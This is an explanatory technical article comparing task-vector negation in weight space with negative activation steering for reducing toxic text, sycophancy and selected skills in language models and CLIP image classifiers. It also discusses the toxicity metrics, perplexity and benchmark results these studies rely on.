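# Removing toxicity and unwanted skills from language models: task vector negation compared with negative activation steering

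## Two ways of subtracting a behavior from a language model

Task vector negation and negative activation steering are two methods for reducing an unwanted behavior in a trained language model, such as writing insults or flattering the user. Both represent the behavior as a list of numbers and subtract that list from the model. Negation subtracts it from the weights, the numbers learned in training and stored in the model's file. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and subtracts it from the activations, the numbers the model computes anew for each text.

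### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. Almost all current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, and sends that vector through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small neural network that works on each token separately. Neither module overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

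$$x_{i+1} = x_i + f_i(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input vector to module $i$ and $f_i(x_i)$ is its output. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, an idea that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, one more matrix converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token.

The residual stream consists of activations, and the weights are the entries of the matrices inside the modules. Llama-3.1-8B, which is often used in this research, has about eight billion weights, while its residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide. A vector covering all the weights is therefore about two million times as long as one covering the residual stream at a single layer.

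Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The procedure nudges the weights step by step so that the text in the dataset becomes more probable. Moving every weight gets expensive in large models, so many researchers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. They freeze each original matrix $W_0$ and learn only an update to it, stored as the product of two thin matrices:

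$$W = W_0 + BA$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ is 4,096 by 32 and $A$ is 32 by 4,096, together they hold about 262,000. The shared dimension, here 32, is the rank of the update. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and updated only two of the four matrices in each attention module. This cut the size of a saved fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and run the result as an ordinary model, or subtract $BA$ again to recover the original.

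### The two vectors and how to subtract them

The task vector comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Take a model with weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, fine-tune a copy on the unwanted behavior until it has weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, and subtract one set from the other, entry by entry. Negation then moves the original model the opposite way:

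$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} - \lambda\tau$$

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the original and 0.62 in the copy. Its entry in the task vector is 0.12, and with a scaling coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.5, the edited weight is $0.50 - 0.5 \times 0.12 = 0.44$. Ilharco and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by trying values on held-out data. If the copy was trained with LoRA, the task vector for each matrix is $BA$ times any scaling constant used in training.

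Adding the whole task vector to the original model gives back the fine-tuned copy exactly, whose behavior is known. Subtracting it extrapolates to weights that no training run has reached. If moving the weights one way makes a model more toxic, moving them the other way may well make it less toxic, but the definition of a task vector does not guarantee this.

A steering vector comes from a contrast between examples. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, describe a typical recipe, which they apply to traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They pair 20 questions with five system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that push toward the trait and with five that push away from it, and sample ten answers to each of the 200 combinations. A second model acts as judge and throws out answers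 that are incoherent or that do not match their label. The researchers then run the model over the remaining texts, record the activations at layer $\ell$ for every token of each answer, and average over tokens and then over answers. With $\bar h^{+}_\ell$ as the mean for answers that show the trait and $\bar h^{-}_\ell$ as the mean for those that do not, the steering vector and its subtraction are:

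$$s_\ell = \bar h^{+}_\ell - \bar h^{-}_\ell, \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell - \alpha s_\ell$$

Steering methods differ in how they compute and apply the vector. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, includes a baseline built from questions that each have a sycophantic and an honest answer, with activations taken at only one token. Some methods use projection to remove the activation's component along $s_\ell$ instead of subtracting a fixed offset. Values of the scaling coefficient $\alpha$ are also hard to compare across experiments. *Playing Devil's Advocate* scales its vectors to length one and then uses a coefficient of −2000 on a Gemma model and −200 on a Qwen model, while other setups use values near 1.

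Negation needs a fine-tuned copy of the model, which requires a training run and enough examples of the bad behavior. Steering needs no training. It uses two contrasting sets of examples and runs the model once over each text. In both cases the vector also picks up whatever else the examples have in common. A copy fine-tuned on abusive web comments also learns what web comments look like, and a contrast between two kinds of system prompt also captures any difference in tone or length between the answers.

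The two methods also act at different times. Negation edits the model's saved weights once, and the edited model then runs like any other, with no extra computation per token. Steering happens during generation. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, the subtraction applies at every token position, so whoever runs the model needs software that can modify activations at the chosen layer. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape and steering to deflecting the model's path through it.

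### Another meaning of "task vector"

Some papers use "task vector" to mean an activation. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, studied in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a rule from examples in its prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model continues with "Yellow". They took a middle-layer activation at the last arrow and inserted it into a run where the prompt had a new word but no examples. They called that activation a task vector and acknowledged in a footnote that they were reusing a term Ilharco and colleagues had coined for directions in weight space.

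The second meaning remains in use. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses it throughout and lists "function vectors" and "in-context vectors" as names for closely related methods. "Steering" is also used loosely. Ilharco and colleagues describe their weight edits as steering a network, and Ostermann and colleagues cite that weight-space result among their evidence for activation steering. From here on, "task vector" means a difference between two sets of weights.

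### Lowering a rate, lowering a score, erasing an ability

Papers on both methods talk about "removing" or "forgetting" a behavior, and they can mean any of three aims that call for different evidence.

Toxicity is usually judged by its rate, because practically any capable model can produce an insult and users care how often it does so unprompted. An edit that brings the rate close to zero succeeds by this standard, even if the right prompt still draws out an insult. Perin and colleagues use a harder test, in which system prompts explicitly push the model toward the unwanted trait, but this test also measures how readily the trait appears.

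For a skill such as solving arithmetic problems or classifying traffic signs, researchers want the edit to lower the model's test score without changing its scores on control tasks, which test abilities the edit is meant to leave alone. A low score may mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or that it still has the knowledge but fails to express it, for instance because it no longer answers in the format the test expects.

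Erasure is a demanding aim because it requires that nobody can recover the ability with clever prompts or a short round of further training. The only way to test this is to try to recover it. Negative steering cannot meet this standard against someone who has the model's weights, because steering doesn't change them.

Ilharco and colleagues do not distinguish among the three. Their section on forgetting covers toxic text and image classification, and its stated motives include complying with regulations and stopping a model from reading personal information in images. That last motive calls for erasure, but they measure rates and scores after the edit and do not try to recover what was removed. Before task vectors were introduced, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) similarly wrote in *RealToxicityPrompts* that models need to "unlearn" toxicity, but measured how often it appears and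 how severe it is.

### How researchers measure toxicity

Researchers use a classifier to rate generated sentences because there are often hundreds of thousands of them, too many for people to read. The standard classifier has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Perspective scores each text from 0 to 1, and researchers commonly count a score above 0.5 as toxic. When Gehman and colleagues compared its ratings with their own, the two agreed on 88 of 100 web documents but only 80 of 100 texts generated by GPT-2. They also warn that such classifiers overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority or is in African American English.

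Researchers disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues treat it as the probability that a text is toxic. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real collection. Even if a score of 0.7 did mean a 70 percent chance of toxicity in that balanced dataset, by Bayes' rule it would mean only about an 11 percent chance in output where one text in twenty is toxic. This problem matters less when comparing a model before and after an edit, provided that the same version of the classifier rates both.

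That condition often isn't met, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of the unchanged prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that labeled 49 percent fewer of them toxic. *Whispering Experts* (2024) uses a separate classifier for this reason, and Ilharco and colleagues use another one, Detoxify. All researchers will need an alternative after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as Perspective's last day. Toxicity figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

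RealToxicityPrompts is the usual source of prompts. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from English web text, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and split each in half. The model continues each first half 25 times, for up to 20 tokens each time. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations counts as toxic. Other papers report the toxic fraction, which is the share of all continuations that count as toxic and can be much lower than the toxicity probability. If each continuation independently had a 5 percent chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be 72 percent. If that chance fell to 1 percent, the toxicity probability would fall to 22 percent, so a fivefold reduction in the toxic fraction would be only a roughly threefold reduction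 in toxicity probability.

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to generate the 274,186 statements in *ToxiGen*. The statements concern 13 minority groups, about half are toxic and half benign, and 98.2 percent contain no slurs or profanity. The dataset was built to train and test classifiers, but later researchers have used it for other purposes. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, fine-tune on it to obtain a toxic task vector and also use it to benchmark the edited model. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts a model with ToxiGen statements and uses Perspective to rate the continuations. Perspective is an awkward choice here because Hartvigsen and colleagues show that it misjudges some ToxiGen-style statements.

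### How researchers measure damage and traits

An edit that reduces a model to gibberish also stops it from writing insults, so every toxicity figure needs a companion that shows what else changed. The oldest such companion is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a reference text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\Big)$$

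A perplexity of 16 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Ilharco and colleagues measure perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Because these articles were written by people, the score can fail to reveal problems in text that the model generates.

Damirchi and colleagues and Perin and colleagues both test knowledge and reasoning with MMLU and GSM8K. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from law to physics. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25 percent. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems that take several steps, and guessing gives a score close to zero. Evaluators usually score MMLU by comparing only the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options, whereas GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution.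 A model that can no longer write coherently can therefore keep much of its MMLU score but lose nearly all of its GSM8K score, so reporting only MMLU may hide the damage.

Traits such as sycophancy have no answer key, so Perin and colleagues have GPT-4.1-mini rate every answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait and, separately, for coherence. They report the average of each score. The trait score means little without the coherence score, just as a toxicity rate means little without perplexity. Perin and colleagues also observe that some prompts reliably bring out a trait while others hardly do, so an average trait score of 50 may come from a model that is thoroughly sycophantic in half its answers rather than moderately sycophantic in all of them.

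Relying on one judge model is a weakness. *PERSONA* (2026) repeats a trait experiment with judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and finds that they largely agree. This makes it less likely that a score reflects one judge's quirks, though three language models can make the same mistakes where a human reader would not.

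## Negating a task vector to reduce toxic text

Ilharco and colleagues first tried negation on toxic text with GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. The largest version they edited, GPT-2 Large, has about 770 million weights, roughly a tenth as many as Llama-3.1-8B. It continues the text it is given and was not trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. About six months later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, repeated the experiment on the same model with LoRA and reduced toxic text even more. Both are early results on a small model, and tests on models with about seven billion weights have gone less well.

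### Building and subtracting the toxic vector

Ilharco and colleagues first trained a model to be toxic, using Civil Comments, a dataset of about two million online comments, each with a toxicity score. They kept only the comments with a score above 0.8. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same cutoff, count 32,464 of them. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 Large on these comments for five passes, with ordinary next-token prediction. The copy produced toxic text 57 percent of the time, compared with 4.8 percent for the original. They subtracted the original weights from the copy's weights to get the toxic task vector.

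To choose the scaling coefficient, the researchers tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They kept the largest one that left perplexity on WikiText-103, which played no part in the fine-tuning, within 0.5 points of the original model's. Because this rule limits the change in perplexity in advance, the experiment measures how far toxicity falls within that limit. The rule also doesn't use toxicity scores, so it can't favor a coefficient whose score was low by chance.

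Finally, they sampled 1,000 texts from each model and rated their toxicity with the classifier Detoxify. Every text began with "I don't care if this is controversial", which they chose to make toxic continuations more likely.

### Extrapolating away from the toxic model

A rearrangement of the formula for negation shows where the edited model lies:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} - \lambda(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}) = (1+\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{pre}} - \lambda\,\theta_{\text{ft}}$$

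The original model and the toxic copy lie on a line through weight space, with the original at 0 and the toxic copy at 1. Averaging the two models gives a point between them, and Ilharco and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance changed steadily along that part of the line. The edited model is at $-\lambda$, on the opposite side of the original from the toxic copy.

Over short distances there is a mathematical reason to expect this to work. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, use a first-order approximation, which treats the effect of a small weight change as linear. For any text $x$,

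$$\log p_{\text{ft}}(x) - \log p_{\text{pre}}(x) \approx \tau^{\top} \nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{pre}}(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{pre}}(x)$ lists how much a small increase in each weight would raise the text's log-probability. Moving the weights by $-\lambda\tau$ instead of $\tau$ multiplies the right-hand side by $-\lambda$, so

$$\log p_{\text{new}}(x) \approx \log p_{\text{pre}}(x) - \lambda\,\big[\log p_{\text{ft}}(x) - \log p_{\text{pre}}(x)\big]$$

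If fine-tuning made an insult eight times as probable, negation with $\lambda = 1$ would make it one-eighth as probable as in the original model, and $\lambda = 0.5$ would make it about one-third as probable. If fine-tuning didn't change a sentence's probability, negation wouldn't either.

The linear approximation already fails in the GPT-2 results. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised WikiText perplexity from 16.4 to 16.6, and subtracting the task vector also raised it, to 16.9. If the effect were linear, subtraction should have lowered perplexity slightly, to 16.2 at the least. Apparently the original weights are already close to optimal for encyclopedia text, at least along this line, so moving in either direction does some harm. That harm limits how much of the vector one can subtract.

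### How negation compares with other edits

Ilharco and colleagues set negation beside three other ways of changing GPT-2 Large:

| Model | Toxic generations | Mean toxicity score | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | 0.45 | above 10¹⁰ |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
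| Random vector | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Negated task vector | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |

Applying a random vector of the same magnitude as the task vector changed nothing, so the drop in toxicity depends on the task vector's direction and not just on disturbing the weights. The obvious alternative is to train the model on non-toxic text. This baseline, trained on Civil Comments with toxicity scores below 0.2, reduced toxicity less and raised perplexity more than negating the task vector did.

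These percentages are counts out of 1,000 texts, so the number of toxic texts fell from 48 to 8. If each text is an independent draw, the 95 percent confidence interval is 3.6 to 6.3 percent for the original model and 0.4 to 1.6 percent for the edited one. The intervals are far apart, so chance can't plausibly explain the drop. The size of the drop is much less certain, because the counts are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about threefold to thirteenfold.

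The lead over fine-tuning on non-toxic comments is even less certain, at 8 toxic texts against 18. If both models had the same true rate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8 percent of the time. These figures account only for chance in sampling texts, and a second fine-tuning run could also give different results.

Tuning also gave negation an advantage over the other edits. The researchers scaled the task vector to fit the perplexity allowance but applied gradient ascent at full strength. In their image-classification experiments, moving only partway toward the gradient-ascent weights gave a better trade-off than negation.

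The effect was weaker on the smaller GPT-2 models. Toxic generations fell from 4.3 to 1.8 percent on GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7 to 2.5 percent on GPT-2 Small, though chance alone could explain the drop on GPT-2 Small. Ilharco and colleagues conclude that negation works better in larger models, but three sizes of one model family are weak evidence for that.

Ilharco and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Large on RealToxicityPrompts, using 1,000 random prompts and a harder set of about 1,200. Expected maximum toxicity fell on both sets with little change in WikiText perplexity, but they acknowledge that much toxicity remained on the harder set. The scores came from Perspective API, and its closure will make results like these impossible to reproduce. Hartmann and colleagues raise this problem for the whole field.

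### When the measurements mislead

Gradient ascent eliminated toxic generations but ruined the model. The method reverses the training objective, so every step makes the toxic comments less probable. A probability can always get closer to zero, so the objective has no minimum. Toxic comments also share their grammar and most of their vocabulary with the rest of English, so training against them made ordinary text less probable too. The model's perplexity rose above 10¹⁰, about 200,000 times the 50,257 that would come from guessing blindly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. At that level, the model gave almost no probability to the words that really came next.

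Detoxify classified none of this model's texts as toxic, yet their mean score was 0.45, close to the 0.56 of the openly toxic copy. This could happen if nearly all the scores were somewhat below the cutoff, perhaps because the broken model kept producing much the same string and Detoxify gave it a middling score. The mean may also be a misprint, because the gradient-ascent versions of GPT-2 Medium and Small have a mean of 0.00. Either way, neither mean is informative when the text is gibberish. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, Detoxify's developers warn that their models work well on text resembling the training data but are likely to fail on unfamiliar toxic language.

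The classifier also makes mistakes on ordinary sentences. The developers report that "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" gets a toxicity score of 99.7 percent, because an insult or swear word almost always produces a high score whatever the writer meant. Zhang and colleagues print a generated text that scores 0.96, in which the speaker refuses to choose between being a progressive and a conservative and calls himself "a free person who makes my own choices". Such errors affect comparisons as well as absolute rates. If negation mostly taught a model to avoid swear words, the model's Detoxify score would drop sharply even if it kept disparaging people in polite language.

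WikiText perplexity has a different limitation, which is that it can stay almost the same when a model's writing changes a lot. More than half of what the toxic copy of GPT-2 Large writes is toxic, yet its perplexity is only 0.2 points above the original's, so perplexity could easily miss subtler damage.

Part of the reason is that the test always supplies a human-written article up to the current word and scores only the next token. When a model generates text, it has to continue from its own earlier words, so small errors can build up into repetition or rambling. Wikipedia also contains hardly any arguments or casual conversation, so a model that had become worse at writing harmless comments could still predict its articles well. The damage is likely to appear on Civil Comments, which is full of arguments and casual conversation.

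Other measures fill some of these gaps. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, also worked on GPT-2 Large, but they used a larger model to compute the perplexity of the generated texts. They also counted the distinct word sequences in the texts and asked people which of two texts was more fluent and more relevant. Several of these measures are needed together because dull text also gets a good (low) perplexity score. In *UniDetox*, one setting of a different detoxification method lowered the output perplexity of Falcon-7B from 10.7 to 7.9. The output became easier to predict because the model repeated itself more, and its diversity score for three-token sequences fell from 0.46 to 0.25.

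Ilharco and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues rely on WikiText perplexity to assess the fluency of their edited GPT-2 models. The two sample texts that Zhang and colleagues print from their negated model are grammatical but wander. One moves from a festival's art program to downloading the works as PDFs. Original GPT-2 often wanders too, so two samples are too few to tell whether negation made this worse. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) still uses WikiText perplexity to assess fluency on newer models, testing a detoxification method on Mistral-7B and three others.

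### Negating a LoRA update

Zhang and colleagues kept the setup of Ilharco and colleagues, including the prompts and the rule for choosing the coefficient. They trained LoRA updates of rank 8 on two of the matrices in each attention module instead of changing all the weights. They counted a text as toxic only if Detoxify scored it above 0.8.

Negating the task vector reduced toxic generations from 5.8 to 0.1 percent and raised perplexity from 16.44 to 16.67. The 0.1 percent is one toxic text in 1,000, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.6 percent. The coefficient was 1, the largest value tried. It used less than half of the allowed increase in perplexity, so a larger coefficient might also have stayed within the limit.

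They also reran the original version, which fine-tunes all weights. Negation reduced toxic generations from 5.8 to 2.0 percent, at a perplexity of 16.94. Ilharco and colleagues had found a sixfold reduction; this one is roughly threefold, which is at the low end of the range consistent with the first experiment's counts.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that LoRA did better because it changes far fewer weights and so disturbs less of the model's existing knowledge. They did not test this explanation, and the LoRA run also made twice as many passes over the comments as full fine-tuning, with a learning rate 50 times as high. It also produced a milder toxic model, in which 34.3 percent of generations were toxic, compared with 50.2 percent for full fine-tuning.

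LoRA brings a trap of its own. A LoRA file stores the factors $B$ and $A$, and it is tempting to negate the update by flipping the sign of every number in the file. Take a tiny example of rank 1:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.6 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Flipping both factors gives the same product again, since two minus signs cancel:

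$$(-B)(-A) = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 \\ -0.1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.6 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = BA$$

Negating both factors of the toxic update $BA$ leaves it unchanged, because $(-B)(-A) = BA$, so adding the result to the original weights reproduces the toxic model. Zhang and colleagues tested this and got 34.3 percent toxic generations and a perplexity of 17.00, identical to the toxic model. Negating only $B$ gives $(-B)A = -BA$, which subtracts the update as intended. A scaling coefficient should also be applied to only one factor. Multiplying both factors by −0.5 adds a quarter of the toxic update, because $(-0.5)^2 = 0.25$, while multiplying only $B$ by −0.5 subtracts half of it.

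How to negate an update depends on how the fine-tuning method applies it. Zhang and colleagues also tested (IA)³, which learns multipliers for some of the model's activations. A multiplier of 1 leaves an activation unchanged, so they negate each multiplier $l$ by replacing it with $2 - l$, which turns 1.2 into 0.8. This reduced toxic generations to 0.9 percent. Flipping the signs instead turns 1.2 into −1.2, which reverses activations that fine-tuning had barely altered. Perplexity then rose to 844 with a coefficient of 1 and to three billion with a coefficient of 0.1. Detoxify again found no toxic text at the 0.1 setting.

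### Attempts on larger models

Besides GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues tested Alpaca-LoRA, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained with LoRA to follow instructions. They used ChatGPT to write instructions that toxic comments from the Civil Comments dataset could plausibly answer, which gave them 26,792 training pairs. After training the LoRA module further on these pairs, they subtracted 0.4 times the resulting change from the original module. They combined the two modules' $A$ and $B$ factors separately, which mixes the $B$ of one with the $A$ of the other, so this does not exactly subtract a task vector.

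The share of toxic answers fell from 20 to 6 percent on 100 test instructions that the researchers classed as toxic, and stayed at zero on 100 normal ones. GPT-4 rated the edited model's answers slightly more helpful on the toxic instructions and slightly less helpful on the normal ones, and the researchers' own blind comparisons found the same pattern. The edited model declined a request to insult someone on the internet, which surprised the researchers because the instruction data contained nothing similar. The threshold for classing an instruction as toxic was a Detoxify score of only 0.01, so some of the toxic instructions were mild, such as one asking for a description of people who express foolish opinions.

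Lu, Isonuma and colleagues ran the most extensive test on larger models, using negation as a baseline for their own method. They trained the toxic copies on 25,150 examples of hate speech and prompted the edited models with statements from ToxiGen, whose toxicity is mostly implicit. They used Detoxify to rate 25 continuations per prompt, and tuned the coefficient separately for each model, with a limit on the perplexity of the generated text.

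Negation worked best on OPT-6.7B, where toxicity probability fell from 0.78 to 0.58. On Falcon-7B, it fell only from 0.60 to 0.52, while output perplexity rose from 10.7 to 32.7 and the MMLU score dropped from 39 to 30 percent, not far above guessing. Toxicity probability did not fall on LLaMA2-7B. Damirchi and colleagues also report that plain negation does not effectively reduce toxicity on that model.

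Reductions look smaller when measured by toxicity probability than by toxic fraction, but that explains only part of the gap between the OPT and GPT-2 results. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, the OPT figures would correspond to a fall from 5.9 to 3.4 percent per text, far less than a sixfold reduction. The trend of better results with size also doesn't continue with GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Its toxicity probability, as rated by Perspective, fell from 0.41 to 0.37.

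The usable coefficients were small, from 0.04 to 0.14, and the safe range varied by model. At a coefficient of 0.14, output perplexity was about 26 on OPT-6.7B, 73 on LLaMA2-7B and 276 on Falcon-7B. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues based each model's perplexity limit on how their own method performed on that model, so the limit was strict for LLaMA2-7B and lenient for Falcon-7B. Negation did poorly on both.

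Results from another baseline, DExperts, suggest why. The version tested also needs a toxic copy of each model, but it leaves the original weights unchanged. At each token it computes $(1+\beta)\log p_{\text{pre}} - \beta \log p_{\text{ft}}$ from the predictions of the original model and the toxic copy, where $\beta$ sets the strength. Weight negation only approximates this formula, and only for small weight changes. DExperts reduced toxicity probability to 0.30 on Falcon-7B and 0.45 on LLaMA2-7B, with output perplexity close to that of negation on both. The toxic copies evidently contained a usable signal about what to avoid, and extrapolating through weight space lost much of it. On OPT-6.7B, however, negation did at least as well as DExperts.

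## Negating a task vector to remove a skill

Negation lowers an image classifier's score on a chosen skill far more reliably than it lowers toxicity in language models with seven billion weights. Most of the evidence comes from CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with text. One network in CLIP turns an image into a vector, and another turns each class name into a vector. CLIP picks the class name whose vector is closest to the image's, so it can attempt a classification task without any training on it.

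### Eight image-recognition skills

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of CLIP on eight datasets. They kept the class-name vectors fixed, so each task vector changes only how the model processes images. Their control task was ImageNet, in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes of animals and objects. For each task vector, they tried coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the largest that preserved at least 95 percent of the original ImageNet accuracy.

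On ViT-L/14, the largest of their three CLIP models, average accuracy on the eight target tasks fell from 64.8 to 19.0 percent, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5 to 72.9 percent. The average hides large differences:

| Target task | Classes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ImageNet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 76.4% | 2.7% | 74.9% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 50.6% | 6.5% | 72.2% |
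| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 58.6% | 6.7% | 72.7% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 60.2% | 7.3% | 73.3% |
| RESISC45 (aerial images) | 45 | 71.0% | 19.7% | 72.9% |
| DTD (textures) | 47 | 55.4% | 26.7% | 72.2% |
| Cars (car models) | 196 | 77.8% | 32.0% | 72.4% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 397 | 68.3% | 50.8% | 72.6% |

Overlap with the control task, ImageNet, seems to explain little of the weak results on Cars and SUN397. ImageNet has its own classes for vehicles and buildings, but when Ilharco and colleagues dropped the overlapping classes, accuracy after negation stayed at 32.0 percent on Cars and fell only from 50.8 to 48.1 percent on SUN397.

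The gain from fine-tuning was a better predictor of how much accuracy fell after subtraction, with larger gains going with larger drops across tasks. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 49 points on traffic signs but only 14 on SUN397. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that when fine-tuning improves a model only slightly, the task vector gives no clear direction for making it worse. This limitation matters because the skills people most want to remove are often ones the model already has in full.

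The two smaller models showed the same pattern. Target accuracy fell from 48.3 to 24.0 percent on ViT-B/32 and from 55.2 to 21.3 percent on ViT-B/16, and each lost about three points on ImageNet. The largest model had the highest target accuracy before negation and the lowest after it, which Ilharco and colleagues interpret as a sign that negation works better in larger models. But ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have about the same number of weights and differ mainly in how finely they divide the image, so the comparison covers only two model sizes.

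Ilharco and colleagues also ran two tests closer to the privacy concerns that motivated the work. The first tested reading text in images. They printed a mismatched class name on each scene and trained the model to predict the written word. Negation then lowered reading accuracy sharply, especially in the larger models, and barely changed ImageNet accuracy. In the second test, they trained the model to recognize about 1,000 celebrities from nearly a million photographs. Negation worked less well here, possibly because fine-tuning had improved recognition only slightly.

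### What the random vector reveals about the ImageNet loss

Ilharco and colleagues also moved ViT-L/14 along random vectors, which they scaled layer by layer to the same magnitude as the task vectors. Average target accuracy fell only to 60.9 percent, but ImageNet accuracy fell to 72.9 percent, the same as with the task vectors. This match suggests, but does not prove, that the ImageNet loss comes entirely from disturbing the weights, regardless of the skill being removed.

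The match in ImageNet accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers used the random vectors in the same way as the task vectors, so the 95 percent rule presumably set their coefficients too. That rule selects the largest edit that keeps ImageNet accuracy at or above 71.7 percent, so two very different vectors can easily end up with similar ImageNet scores. The target scores are more informative because, for the same loss on ImageNet, the task vectors removed 45.8 points of target accuracy and the random vectors removed 3.9.

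On MNIST, negation left ImageNet accuracy at 74.9 percent. This is far enough above the limit that the search had probably reached the maximum coefficient of 1. The matching random vector left accuracy at 72.8 percent, even though its coefficient could not have exceeded 1. An arbitrary change to the weights apparently did more harm here than a change at least as large along the task vector. Some of the loss on other tasks may therefore come from changing the weights at all, but these experiments can't separate that effect from damage to features that the target task and ImageNet share.

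### When subtraction should affect only one skill

One proposed explanation for why negation can be selective is that task vectors for different skills are nearly orthogonal (the cosine of the angle between them is close to zero). Ilharco and colleagues found this for most pairs of their tasks, but not for related tasks, such as the three that involve reading digits. Subtracting the MNIST vector might therefore also make the model worse at reading house numbers, and a control task made up of animals and objects would not reveal this.

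A weight change can harm other skills even when it is nearly orthogonal to their task vectors. In a space with hundreds of millions of dimensions, a random vector is almost orthogonal to every task vector, yet random vectors still lowered ImageNet accuracy. The harm depends on how the change affects the model's outputs.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, define the required property in terms of those outputs and call it weight disentanglement. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the model's output for input $x$, and let $D_t$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $t$. The model is disentangled with respect to the task vectors $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_T$ if

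$$f\Big(x;\ \theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \tau_t\Big) = g_0(x) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(x;\ \alpha_t\tau_t)$$

where each $g_t$ is zero for inputs outside $D_t$, and $g_0$ is zero for inputs that belong to any of the tasks. For a single negated vector, this means that $f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}-\lambda\tau) = f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}})$ for every input outside the target task. Perfect disentanglement would have left ImageNet accuracy unchanged. It would not guarantee that accuracy on the target task falls, because the definition doesn't restrict what happens to inputs inside $D_t$.

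The definition also assumes that no input belongs to two tasks. This is reasonable for handwritten digits and satellite images, but it excludes many skills of language models. A math word problem requires reading, planning and arithmetic, so it can't belong to arithmetic alone.

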